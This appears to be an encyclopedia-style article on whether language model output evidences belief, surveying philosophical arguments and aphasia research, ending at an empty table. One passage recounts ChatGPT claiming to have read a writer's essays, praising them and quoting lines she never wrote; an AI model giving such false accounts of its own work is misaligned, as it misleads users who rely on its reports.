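# Language model output as evidence of belief, knowledge and opinion, and the dissociation test

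## What it means for words to be evidence of a belief

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage continues. Asked for the capital of Spain, it will produce "Madrid is the capital of Spain". When a person says this, listeners normally take the sentence to show what the speaker believes. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether the model's sentence shows anything similar. Some argue that fluent text is no evidence of beliefs behind it. Others reply that suitable behaviour is all the evidence anyone needs, for machines or for people. Part of the dispute concerns the dissociation test, a thought experiment about whether a system's knowledge or beliefs would survive the removal of its language. The question is increasingly a practical one in artificial intelligence research, because researchers define deception and scheming partly by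 what the deceiver believes. As *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) points out, such labels are useful only if people can elicit a model's beliefs and predict its actions from them.

The philosopher G. E. Moore stated in 1942 that whoever asserts something implies that they believe or know it at the time. This principle is what lets us infer a person's beliefs from their words. It also explains why "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true together. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes two situations in which a speaker, Robin, might say this sentence. If Robin is giving her view of the weather, the remark makes no sense. If a teacher has asked her to read "It is raining" off a worksheet and add a comment of her own, it does make sense, because reading aloud doesn't commit her to anything. The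 evidence of belief therefore comes from the act of asserting, not from the words alone. Philosophers still dispute whether a language model can assert anything. If it cannot, its output is closer to Robin reading from the worksheet than to Robin giving her view of the weather.

The idea that conversation reveals a mind is much older than computers. In the seventeenth century, René Descartes argued that no machine could arrange words to answer sensibly whatever anyone said in its presence, and he treated this ability as the only reliable outward sign of thought. Alan Turing gave conversation a similar role in his 1950 imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text. However, as Freire, Nahon and colleagues note in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Turing did not treat success in the game as logically sufficient for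 thinking.

### How a language model produces text

Until a few years ago no machine could keep up a varied conversation, so nobody had to decide how much one would prove. Now the details of the machinery matter. A language model is a neural network: layers of simple numerical units, joined by connections whose strengths (the weights) come from training rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for each token that might come next:

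P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", for example, "be" may get the highest probability. The program picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the sequence and runs the calculation again. A three-paragraph answer takes several hundred rounds.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, divide training into two stages. In pretraining, the network processes text, often trillions of words, while an algorithm adjusts its weights so that it assigns higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. In post-training, developers train it further on sample exchanges and on rankings in which people favour helpful, honest and harmless responses.

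Training a network to predict tokens might produce a shallow store of phrases or something much richer, and finding out which requires experiments on the trained network. Concluding that a language model has no beliefs because it only predicts tokens is an example of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Anyone who concludes this overlooks post-training and confuses the objective that shaped the network with a complete description of what the network does.

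*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) distinguishes the assistant that users meet from the network that produces it, comparing the network to an author and the assistant to one of its characters. In one example, a base model completes a story about Linda, who asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, the model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know, but nobody would take David's beliefs for the model's own. On this account, post-training selects and refines one of the many characters the base model can produce, the helpful assistant, and users read that character's lines. Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to talk about the character's beliefs and more hazardous to talk about the network's, though they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account covers.

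One set of weights serves many users at once, and if a user writes that her sister lives in Oslo, this affects only the replies in her conversation. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) therefore distinguish the model from the instance, which is the model as it runs on a single conversation. The message about Oslo may change what that instance believes, if it believes anything, but it doesn't change the model. Beckmann and Butlin call the instance "virtual" to distinguish it from a physical machine. Hardware is a poor candidate for the owner of a belief, since one conversation may move between servers in different states, while a single processor handles many conversations together. They regard the instance as one of the strongest candidates for a mind, if there is one, along with two options that involve the persona. David Chalmers takes a similar view in *What We Talk to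 When We Talk to Language Models*, where he argues that users talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, and that these have "quasi-beliefs". The question "does it believe that?" is therefore incomplete until someone says what "it" refers to.

### Belief, knowledge, opinion and credence

Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define belief in the philosophical sense as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. People believe that they have heads, for example, without having to think about it. Beliefs guide inference and action, so someone who thinks rain is coming and wants to stay dry will take an umbrella. Knowledge is belief that is true and well supported. Daniel Dennett distinguishes belief from opinion, which is a position that someone puts into words and is prepared to defend.

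A language model's reliable answers do not settle whether it knows anything, because we can also learn from things that know nothing. One argument that models have beliefs is that they reliably give Paris as the capital of France, so they know it, and knowing something involves believing it. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, find this too simple. People come to know things by consulting a dictionary, but it seems doubtful that the dictionary knows them. Similarly, tracks in the snow carry information about which animals passed by, though the snow knows nothing about wildlife.

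Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model needs more than information to have beliefs: its internal states must have truth as their standard. Falsity alone makes a belief defective, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining, falsely, that one is head chef at a French restaurant. The only standard for a base model's states, they argue, is the training text, and a state that represents the world wrongly can meet that standard if it helps to predict the text. Post-training that rewards truthful answers can add truth as a standard, so a model trained in this way might have beliefs even though its base model has none. They acknowledge a gap in the argument, because human raters reward answers they believe to be true, whether or not they are. They add that our own perception raises a similar problem, since it may connect us only to how the world appears.

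Belief also comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1, so a credence of 0.99 that Paris is in France is a very firm belief. It is easy to mistake a language model's probabilities for credences. But a next-token probability attaches to a fragment of text and measures how likely that fragment is to come next, while a credence attaches to a whole claim. Hofweber and colleagues propose a way across. Put the question "Is it the case that p?" to the model and add up the probabilities of every continuation that amounts to a yes; call the total as(p). Do the same for every continuation that amounts to a no, and call it ds(p). The model's credence in p is then

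cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Dividing by the sum excludes evasions. If the yes-continuations total 0.60, the no-continuations total 0.15, and other replies, such as a refusal to comment, make up the remaining 0.25, the credence is 0.60 / 0.75, or 0.80. Millière and Buckner report an objection from Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, who see no workable way to infer confidence in a proposition from the probability of a string of tokens. Hofweber and colleagues limit the measure to beliefs that a model reveals in its answers, and say that it will not work for a model that has developed the ability to lie.

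### Three theories of what a belief is

Philosophers also disagree about what it takes to have a belief, and the answer affects what would count as finding one in a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) sets out the main positions.

Representationalism holds that to believe something is to have an internal state that represents it and plays the right causal role, such as being available for reasoning and planning. On this view, behaviour is evidence of the belief, and two systems that behave alike could differ in whether they believe anything.

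According to dispositionalism, to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as though it were true, for example by agreeing when asked or showing surprise on learning that it is false. On this view, the believer's internal structure matters only insofar as it supports those dispositions.

According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs if and only if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour well enough. The patterns that matter on this view are ones an outside observer could find, and some interpretationists argue that language models already show such patterns.

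Suppose that twenty messages after a user mentions her sister in Oslo, the assistant suggests a Norwegian phrasebook for her next family visit. An interpretationist may be content to say that the instance formed a belief and used it. A representationalist might agree, as Beckmann and Butlin observe of cases like this, but would also look inside the network for a state that carries the information and contributes to the reply. A dispositionalist would want to know how the instance responds across a wider range of prompts. All three could still disagree with deflationism, which *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) defines as the view that every attribution of mental states to language models is a mistake.

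### Having beliefs and showing them

Whether a language model has beliefs is a separate question from whether its output shows that it has them. A model could have beliefs that its words do not reveal, as people sometimes do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who believes that Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet about it. A base model given the opening of a flat-earth pamphlet will tend to continue the pamphlet, whatever its internal states represent about the shape of the planet. The same difficulty arises when an assistant plays a character on request. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) takes up a contrast that Chalmers draws between playing a part and truly becoming the character. If the model is merely playing, the character's statements are poor evidence of what the model takes to be true.

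True sentences can also occur without belief, as they do in a dictionary. Even a good record of prediction may not settle whether a system has beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* grants that a sceptic could accept all of its results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. A representationalist can make that denial much more easily than an interpretationist can.

How much a given sentence shows depends on what else might have produced it. An observation favours one hypothesis over a rival if it is more probable on the first than on the rival, and the ratio of the two probabilities, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* describes a family of views, likelihoodism, on which a statistician should report only this kind of comparative support. Anyone willing to start from a prior, a probability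 assigned before the observation, can go further with Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In this example with invented numbers, a system either believes that Paris is the capital of France or merely continues text as its training makes likely, and each hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.50. Asked for the capital, a believer would say "Paris" with probability 0.98, and a mere text-continuer would say it with probability 0.95, since the phrase is so common. The likelihood ratio is about 1.03, so a correct answer raises the probability of belief only from 0.50 to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.95), or about 0.51. If a believer would pass a different test with probability 0.9 and a text-continuer with probability 0.3, the ratio is 3, and a pass raises the probability of belief from 0.50 to 0.75.

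A test can distinguish between the rival hypotheses only if they predict different results. How hard the test would be for a person doesn't matter. A question in advanced chemistry doesn't help if the training text contains the answer. Asking many easy questions adds less evidence than it seems to. If the answers were independent, a hundred correct ones would give a likelihood ratio of about 22. But the 0.95 was only a guess about how good a text-continuer can be, and a hundred correct answers might just mean that the guess was too low.

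Grzankowski and colleagues describe a student who does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests but scores at chance on tests set by other instructors. Perhaps the student cheated, or the tutor had been reusing questions and the student had memorised the answers. Only the other instructors' tests could distinguish understanding from memory. Failures also need careful interpretation. Language models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry", which Grzankowski and colleagues attribute to the network receiving the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry". A system with good beliefs about spelling might fail that test, so failing it is weak evidence that a system lacks such beliefs.

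Zheng and colleagues tested twelve models on Moore's paradox, using sentences like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" and asking whether Robin, the speaker, was making sense. The models largely recognised the oddness when Robin asserted the sentence. When she was reading it from a worksheet, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched on and 40 with it off. For an ordinary control sentence, the increases were 6 and 15 points. A system that understood how assertion commits a speaker to a belief would behave like this, but so would one that had absorbed what philosophers have written about the paradox. Some of the models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning.

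The researchers therefore looked for a case where the two explanations make different predictions. They asked each model what it could say in various situations, and separately which situations a speaker of a given sentence might be in. If a model judges Robin by reasoning about speakers, the two sets of answers should match, but they did not. When the models took the role of a speaker whose evidence shows that the gate is closed but who believes it is open, they would say only that the gate is not closed. As listeners, they judged that such a person might say the Moore sentence. Switching reasoning on made these mismatches more frequent. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. However, a model might reason about speakers badly, so the mismatches make it less likely that the models reason about speakers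 but do not rule it out.

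## Arguments that fluent text does not reveal beliefs

The models in the Moore's paradox experiment seemed to have learned about sentences without learning about speakers, and fluent text in general raises the same worry. People seldom come across a coherent sentence that nobody composed, so they treat coherence as a sign of thought. This works well with human speakers, because anyone who says "You're 15, you can't go to a bar" has done a little reasoning. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, warn against applying this habit to machines. They call it a fallacy to infer that whatever is good at language must be good at thought, and they point out that people made this mistake even with ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s.

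### Fluency and thought

The warning depends on distinguishing formal competence from functional competence. Formal competence means getting the form of language right. For example, an English speaker says "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", not "is asleep", although the nearest noun is singular, and accepts "a beautiful five days in New York" but rejects "a days". Functional competence means using language to do things in the world, which draws on reasoning, general knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. Brain scans and studies of people with aphasia indicate that the human brain uses different machinery for language and for these other abilities. If formal competence can exist without functional competence, a fluent passage is evidence only of formal competence, not of knowledge or reasoning.

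Mahowald and colleagues illustrate the gap with completions of "The meaning of life is". A program that had counted three-word sequences in *Moby-Dick* produced gibberish. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, wrote grammatical English that made little sense, such as "everything about being with people is tied to those characteristics". GPT-4's answer was both grammatical and sensible. Correct grammar therefore appeared in an earlier model than sensible content did. Mahowald and colleagues also warn against the reverse mistake, since some critics conclude that a model must be a poor model of language because it reasons badly.

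When they wrote, in April 2024, the best models handled English grammar almost as well as people do, but their functional competence was patchy. More training text had greatly improved their grammar but had helped their reasoning less, and developers had begun to compensate with human feedback and external tools. That assessment is now out of date. When Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026). In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*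 (The Decoder, May 2026). In December a model at Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, with a five-page counterexample, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026).

Models are still somewhat uneven on questions that people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) gave 18 models 544 such questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeats and close variants.

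The warning about fluency still holds as a rule about what counts as evidence. The evidence that a model can reason mathematically is that its proofs are correct and that nobody had written them down before, so the model can't have copied them. Their grammar is not evidence, since GPT-2's sentences were grammatical too. Mahowald and colleagues leave room for this, because they accept that a network can learn non-linguistic abilities from text. A long original proof is also better evidence of belief-like states than any amount of good prose, because it requires carrying intermediate results forward to later steps, which is part of what beliefs do. But mathematics is unusual because a reader can check every line of a proof from the page alone, while most of our beliefs are about things that someone had to observe.

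### Continuing a text and sharing a world

This contact with the world is what the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, finds missing. The argument has four premises:

1. A bare model, with no chat program around it, does one thing: it estimates what text is likely to come next.
2. An estimate of which words follow which is not a belief about what the words describe.
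3. A system can have beliefs about the world only if it can tell truth from falsehood, and for this it needs some way to check words against something besides its own words, such as by looking or by asking other people.
4. A bare model has no such way, and neither does a simple chatbot that someone builds from it.

It follows that neither the model nor the simple chatbot has beliefs in the full sense.

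Shanahan supports the second premise with prompts for a model to complete. Given "The first person to walk on the Moon was", it will probably produce "Neil Armstrong". Given a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring, it will produce "the Shire", and given "Twinkle twinkle", it will produce "little star". To us these are a fact about the world, a fact about a novel and part of a nursery rhyme, but the model does the same thing each time. Even if it knows which words come next, that is different from knowing that something is true. "Twinkle twinkle little" doesn't express a thought, so knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle twinkle" isn't knowledge of a fact the words express. By the same reasoning, knowing that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" falls short of knowing where Burundi is.

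One reply is that training may have produced internal mechanisms that deserve to be called knowledge or belief, because such mechanisms help with prediction. Millière and Buckner similarly complain that people confuse the training objective with a description of what the network does. Shanahan answers that, whatever the mechanisms are, the model has nothing outside the text to check its words against. Another objection is that most people who believe that Burundi is south of Rwanda have never checked. But the requirement is that a believer be able to check beliefs against something outside the text, not that each belief has been checked, and someone who has never looked at a map of Africa still knows what it would be to look at one.

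In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that the original argument was about when the word "belief" is appropriate, and rejects the common reading that a language model is "just" a next-token predictor and can never have beliefs. Less caution is needed as a system gains abilities. For example, a person who is unsure whether a pot is full of water can walk over, look into it and come back with a different opinion. Shanahan regards situations like this as the ones in which the word was originally used. A bare model is far from this situation, and a chatbot is a little closer because it at least does something. A system that takes in images is closer still, one that can fetch web pages or run programs is closer than that, and one that controls a robot is the closest of these.

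Many of the systems now in use are fairly high on this scale. Suppose a coding assistant writes that its program works, runs the tests, finds that two of them fail, and withdraws the statement. This is roughly the pot example, with a test suite in place of the water. The 2022 argument therefore applies most strongly to the bare model, which hardly anyone talks to, and less strongly to the agents that people increasingly use. How much less depends on whether a test result that reaches the network as more text counts as contact with the world, and Shanahan's scale suggests that it does to some degree.

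### Imitation as an explanation

Suppose an assistant writes, "I used to think the bridge opened in 1932, but I've changed my mind." If a person wrote this, it would be good evidence that they had held a belief and changed it. But the training text contains many people saying they have changed their minds, and a network that had learned to imitate them would produce the sentence whether or not anything inside it resembled a belief. The argument from origins extends this reasoning to human-like behaviour in general. Such behaviour is evidence of a mind when a mind best explains it, but training on human text already explains a language model's behaviour, so that behaviour is no longer evidence of a mind.

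In 2023, Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch described how this problem affects tests for sentience, the capacity to feel. Researchers look for feeling in animals through behavioural markers, such as an injured animal tending its wound. Andrews and Birch argue that language models can "game" such markers because the training text is full of people's descriptions of how they feel. Gaming in this sense doesn't require any intention to deceive. A marker that works for crabs fails for language models because the models, unlike crabs, have learned from text what people do when they are in pain.

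Grzankowski and colleagues call this kind of argument the etiological strategy, after etiology, the study of causes. They distinguish versions meant to show that mental states are superfluous from versions meant to rule them out. In the first kind, a critic argues that training on people's reports of experience explains a model's reports of experience, or that next-token prediction explains its apparent assertions, so there is no need to add experiences or beliefs. In the second kind, a critic might argue that understanding requires a history of real conversation, or that pain requires a body, and that a language model doesn't meet the requirement.

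The argument that beliefs are superfluous succeeds only if the explanation from training competes with the explanation from beliefs and is better. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that the two usually compete. Neuroscience can explain why someone reached for a glass, and so can her thirst, and few people think they must choose between these explanations. Next-token prediction also covers many different tasks. Continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a small exercise in logic. A network might fail to learn logic from such examples, but the training objective does not prevent it from doing so.

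The explanation from training is simpler because it leaves out beliefs, but it fits any output, including outputs that contradict each other, so it predicts almost nothing. In a Sally-Anne task, a child or a model has to say where Sally will look for an object that someone moved while she was away. If a model succeeds because it can represent what other people believe, it should also succeed on different-looking tasks that need the same ability, which researchers can test. A critic may answer that the explanation from training also makes a prediction, that the model will fail when the details change. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this prediction belongs to a narrower hypothesis, that the model matches surface patterns. Training on text is compatible with both surface matching and the real ability.

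Those who argue that models lack mental states have a heavier burden of proof, because they must show both that a proposed requirement for mental states is real and that models fail it. People's preferences guide post-training, so it would be unsurprising if a model learned something about what people think and want.

Grzankowski and colleagues grant that the argument from origins has considerable force against reports of conscious experience. The training data are full of such reports, which plausibly explains completely why a model produces them. The same reasoning seems to apply to reports of belief. A system that imitates its training text is about as likely to write "I firmly believe that" whether or not it has beliefs, so the phrase is almost no evidence of belief. Imitation is much less able to explain a correct answer to a problem that nobody had solved. The argument from origins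 is therefore strongest against a model's reports about itself, and weaker against evidence from how it uses information in situations unlike those in its training text.

### Whether the sentences mean anything

Some philosophers and linguists deny that a model's sentences mean what they appear to mean, which everyone discussed so far has assumed. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it is good at finding patterns and eventually learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and sends the replies itself. The octopus can handle small talk, and when the remaining islander describes a coconut catapult, it can get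 by with a compliment. But when she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, it cannot help, because it has never connected those words with bears or sticks.

Bender and Koller conclude that a system cannot learn meaning from the form of language alone. In their thought experiment, an octopus that has learned only from two people's messages cannot give useful advice about a bear attack. This is a poor guide to how language models perform, because they train on an enormous amount of writing, including advice about bears. But a useful answer would not show that the octopus meant anything by it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) take this part of the argument further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produced them had certain intentions, that language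 models cannot have those intentions, and that their outputs therefore have no meaning. If they are right, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is neither true nor false when a language model produces it, and the sentence makes no claim that could express a belief.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is a speaker, Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks the thing in the window is an animal. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to be talking about that. Most people would still judge that what Sita said is false, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that her intention settles which kind of bat she was talking about. They extend the point to unambiguous words, because any string of sounds could mean something else in another possible language, and a speaker's intentions help determine which language she is using. The intentions needn't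 be conscious. It is enough that Sita's thought about the animal explains why she spoke.

They point out that a model's tokens often don't match units of meaning, and that "bat" gets the same numerical code whichever kind of bat the writer meant. The network then learns which codes tend to occur together. When Sita is asked how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers a subway line and reports it. They argue that a model has no memories of either place, only of sequences of codes. Its outputs seem meaningful because we supply the meaning, as we would if an ant happened to trace Sita's sentence in the sand. They call this "ersatz meaning" and accept that we can learn from it. For example, if we ask whether any mammals can fly and the answer mentions a bat, we take it to mean the animal because that reading is the useful one.

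Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, present the dispute as three claims that cannot all be true:

1. What chatbots produce is meaningful.
2. It is meaningful only if chatbots have intentions to communicate.
3. Chatbots have no such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that chatbot output is meaningful. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold that chatbots have intentions, and that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. Stone and Stojnić accept that the output is meaningful and that chatbots lack intentions, but deny that meaning depends on intentions, in machines or in people.

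Their evidence comes from human mistakes. A trivia contestant who means to say "cats" but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae" has said something false and loses the point. The word "rats" kept its ordinary meaning although the speaker never intended to use it. Similarly, a doctor who accidentally sends a nurse a message meant for her child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm", has sent a meaningful instruction, and a nurse who acts on it is not imagining its meaning. On their account, a word's identity depends on which entry in the speaker's mental dictionary produced it, and on the history that connects this entry to other people's uses of the word. The account also fits Sita, whose dictionary supplied the word for the animal, but her case can't be used to choose between the two theories because her intention matches her word. Slips of the tongue can, because the intention and the word differ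 and we judge what was said by the word.

What a pronoun refers to seems to depend on the speaker's intention even more than what a noun refers to, since "she" could refer to almost any woman. Stone and Stojnić respond with a sentence from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Listeners hear a mistake, as though the speaker had called Reagan "her", even if the speaker explains that she meant Thatcher, who was an available referent and would have made good sense. This suggests that a rule of language determines the referent and that the speaker's intention can't override it.

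The case against models also has a factual weakness. "Bat" enters the network with one code, but Stone and Stojnić explain that the network then computes a new representation for each occurrence of a word from the words around it. During training, the representations of some occurrences of "racket" move towards those of "tennis" and "serve", and others towards those of "din" and "banging". Researchers have found strong evidence that models distinguish word senses in this way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can therefore no longer base their point on the single code, though they could reply that distinguishing patterns of text is still not the same as having a thought about bats.

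Stone and Stojnić call meaning "a low bar", and their main example illustrates why. In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published her conversation with ChatGPT about which of her essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT called one of them stunning and assured her that it was reading every word, although it had not retrieved the text, and it quoted lines that she had never written. Those statements must mean something to be false, but they can be false without anything in ChatGPT having taken them to be true. Stone and Stojnić leave open whether a chatbot itself ever means what its sentences mean, so their case against the meaninglessness argument gives very little support to the view that machines have beliefs.

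### Libraries, librarians and new names

A more direct argument from meaning to belief starts by comparing language models to libraries. The psychologist Alison Gopnik describes them as a "cultural technology" that passes on what people have written and has no thoughts of its own. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view bibliotechnism and ask how it could explain meaningful text that nobody wrote. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even if the page fell into the machine by accident, because the copy gets its meaning from the original. But a language model's sentences are often new, so there is no original sentence to copy.

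They defend the library view by starting with simpler programs. One draws single words at random from human writing. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the words happen to form "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the string as a whole means nothing, in their judgment, because the words lined up by chance. A second program takes a human sentence and replaces the names in it with other names. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false, and therefore meaningful, although perhaps nobody has ever thought it. This sentence has meaning because the program reliably preserves the structure of its input. A language model is far more complicated, but it too might preserve features of human text that make a new sentence meaningful.

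Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model passes on only statistical patterns. In their example, a community's language has exactly the grammar and word patterns of English but wildly different meanings. A model trained on that community's writings would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English, so the outputs cannot depend on what the words mean. A supporter of the view that models are like libraries can reply that a photocopier would also make the same marks in both communities, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning. The disagreement is then about how much a process can rearrange its source before the meaning is lost.

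Bibliotechnism has more difficulty explaining new names. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to invent a name for a real historical figure and describe that person under it. It produced "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, took part in the Terror through the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name appears to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited this reference from the training text, where nobody used it for him. A simple explanation is that GPT-4 intended to refer to Robespierre, which would make it more like a librarian than a library. Because this explanation works well, Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone with some confidence in interpretationism should count such cases as evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

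Stone and Stojnić offer an explanation that does not appeal to intentions. Suppose a friend plays the same game and means to describe the politician Paul Barras, but muddles the history so badly that the description fits Robespierre. They judge that "Marion Starlight" still refers to Robespierre. The example shows that a new name can refer to someone other than the person intended. It less clearly shows that a name can refer when nobody intended anything, because the friend did mean to name somebody. Even so, it weakens the evidence for belief. If the facts in a description can determine what a new name refers to, we only need to explain how GPT-4 produced a description that fits one man so well, and a library with a good enough index might be able to produce one without having beliefs.

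### Association without inference

Even if a model has thoughts, it may lack anything that works as our beliefs do. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) respond to Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang's argument that ChatGPT does not think. Stoljar and Zhang argue that if ChatGPT thinks, it is rational, meaning that most of its inferences are correct. But they also argue that if it thinks, it is not rational, because it would be drawing conclusions about the world from premises about patterns of words. Gottlieb and colleagues reject the claim that a thinker must be rational. Someone who infers badly is still thinking, and a teacher who finds a bad inference in a student's homework does not conclude that the student made no inference.

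Gottlieb and colleagues propose that if language models think at all, they probably only associate. In an inference, one thought supports another, as when someone sees wet ground and concludes that it rained, whereas in an association one thought merely brings up another, as "Paris" brings up "France". Reasons can directly change an inference but not an association. Someone who was sick after eating lutefisk will feel queasy at the smell of it, even after learning that poison was the real cause. Only two things directly weaken an association: extinction, in which the two items repeatedly occur apart, and counterconditioning, in which one item comes to have the opposite value, pleasant or unpleasant. By Gottlieb and colleagues' test, a step from one thought to another is probably associative if extinction and counterconditioning can directly change it and reasons cannot.

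Proponents of this argument apply the dissociation test to the ways people change a model's behavior. Further pretraining looks like extinction. A model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will follow "sleep" with "furiously" until it has seen the words apart often enough. Fine-tuning looks like counterconditioning, since low ratings discourage a model from replying "that's a stupid question". Changing a setting such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the program picks tokens, is more like putting an electrode in someone's brain, and reveals nothing about how the thoughts were connected beforehand.

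Conversation is the hard case, because users can give a model what look like reasons. If a user types that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, and asks what goes with 4, the model answers 9. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this looks like real learning and not much like association. But they argue that a reason can move someone only if she believes it, and that a model's beliefs, if it has any, are stored in its weights, which conversation does not change. On their view, a model cannot come to believe "Baltimore is not in Texas" because a user types it, so it cannot respond to that sentence as a reason.

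Someone might object that models do infer, since the proofs of 2026 are hard to picture as a string of associations. Gottlieb and colleagues anticipate this kind of objection by comparing inference in models to sight. The visual system performs something like inferences to work out what is in front of us, but we don't infer anything when we see a chair. A model could likewise have a capacity that involves inference without itself inferring. The comparison fits a proof less well than it fits vision, because a model that reasons in writing sets out its steps and uses earlier ones to reach later ones.

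The weakest premise is that beliefs must be in the weights. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish the model from the instance, and an instance might believe that the user's sister lives in Oslo although the weights never change. Gottlieb and colleagues mostly discuss the underlying model and hope that the difference does not matter, but their treatment of conversation depends on it. If the instance holds the belief, a correction about Baltimore may affect what it believes after all. It is harder to tell whether the instance would be responding to a reason or only continuing a different text, since the transcript could look the same in both cases.

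## What people keep when they lose language

Brain damage sometimes destroys a person's language but spares much of their thinking, so researchers can study human thought without relying on transcripts. When a patient loses one ability but keeps another, neurologists call it a dissociation and take it as a sign that the two abilities are separate. The dissociation test for language models is based on these cases, so it matters how much language the patients lost and how much thinking they kept.

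### What global aphasia takes away

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, most often a stroke in the left half of the brain. Some people with aphasia understand most of what they hear but speak haltingly, while others speak fluently but understand little. People with global aphasia have great trouble both understanding and producing language, spoken or written (Adams, *Global aphasia and the language of thought*, 2020). In Nautilus' *Language Is the Scaffold of the Mind* (2019), Anna Ivanova, who studies language in the brain, asks readers to imagine waking up with global aphasia, unable to think of words for the objects in the room, read the text on their phone or understand other people's speech.

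Hardly anyone loses all language, however. Rosemary Varley, the neuroscientist behind many of the patient studies, worked mainly with men who had lost their grammar but still understood many single words. When they heard "The lion killed the man", they could not use the sentence to choose between a picture of a lion killing a man and one of a man killing a lion. Adams describes these men as having global aphasia, but Willems, Benn and colleagues (2011), in *Communicating without a functioning language system*, apply the term to only one of their four patients and say the others have severe agrammatic aphasia, meaning a loss of grammar.

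### Causes, arithmetic and other minds

One of the men, a retired police officer known in the research as S.A., took part in a study that Varley and Michael Siegal published in 2000. They tested his causal reasoning with cards that showed an event on the left and three pictures on the right, from which he had to pick the likely cause. For a car that had hit a tree, the choices were an alcoholic drink, a helicopter and an axe. He also took Picture Arrangement, a part of a standard intelligence test in which people put drawings in order to tell a story. By Adams's account, he scored at the 84th percentile. A second man, M.R., whom Varley, Siegal and Want studied in 2001, scored at the 64th.

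In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) gave written arithmetic problems to three men with severe aphasia, S.A., P.R. and S.O. S.O. was a former professor who was very good at mathematics. Some of the problems had something like a grammar. Swapping the numbers in 59 − 13 changes the answer, just as swapping the nouns in a sentence can change who killed whom. The brackets in 36 ÷ (3 × 2) make the answer 6, whereas ignoring them and working from left to right would give 24.

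| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
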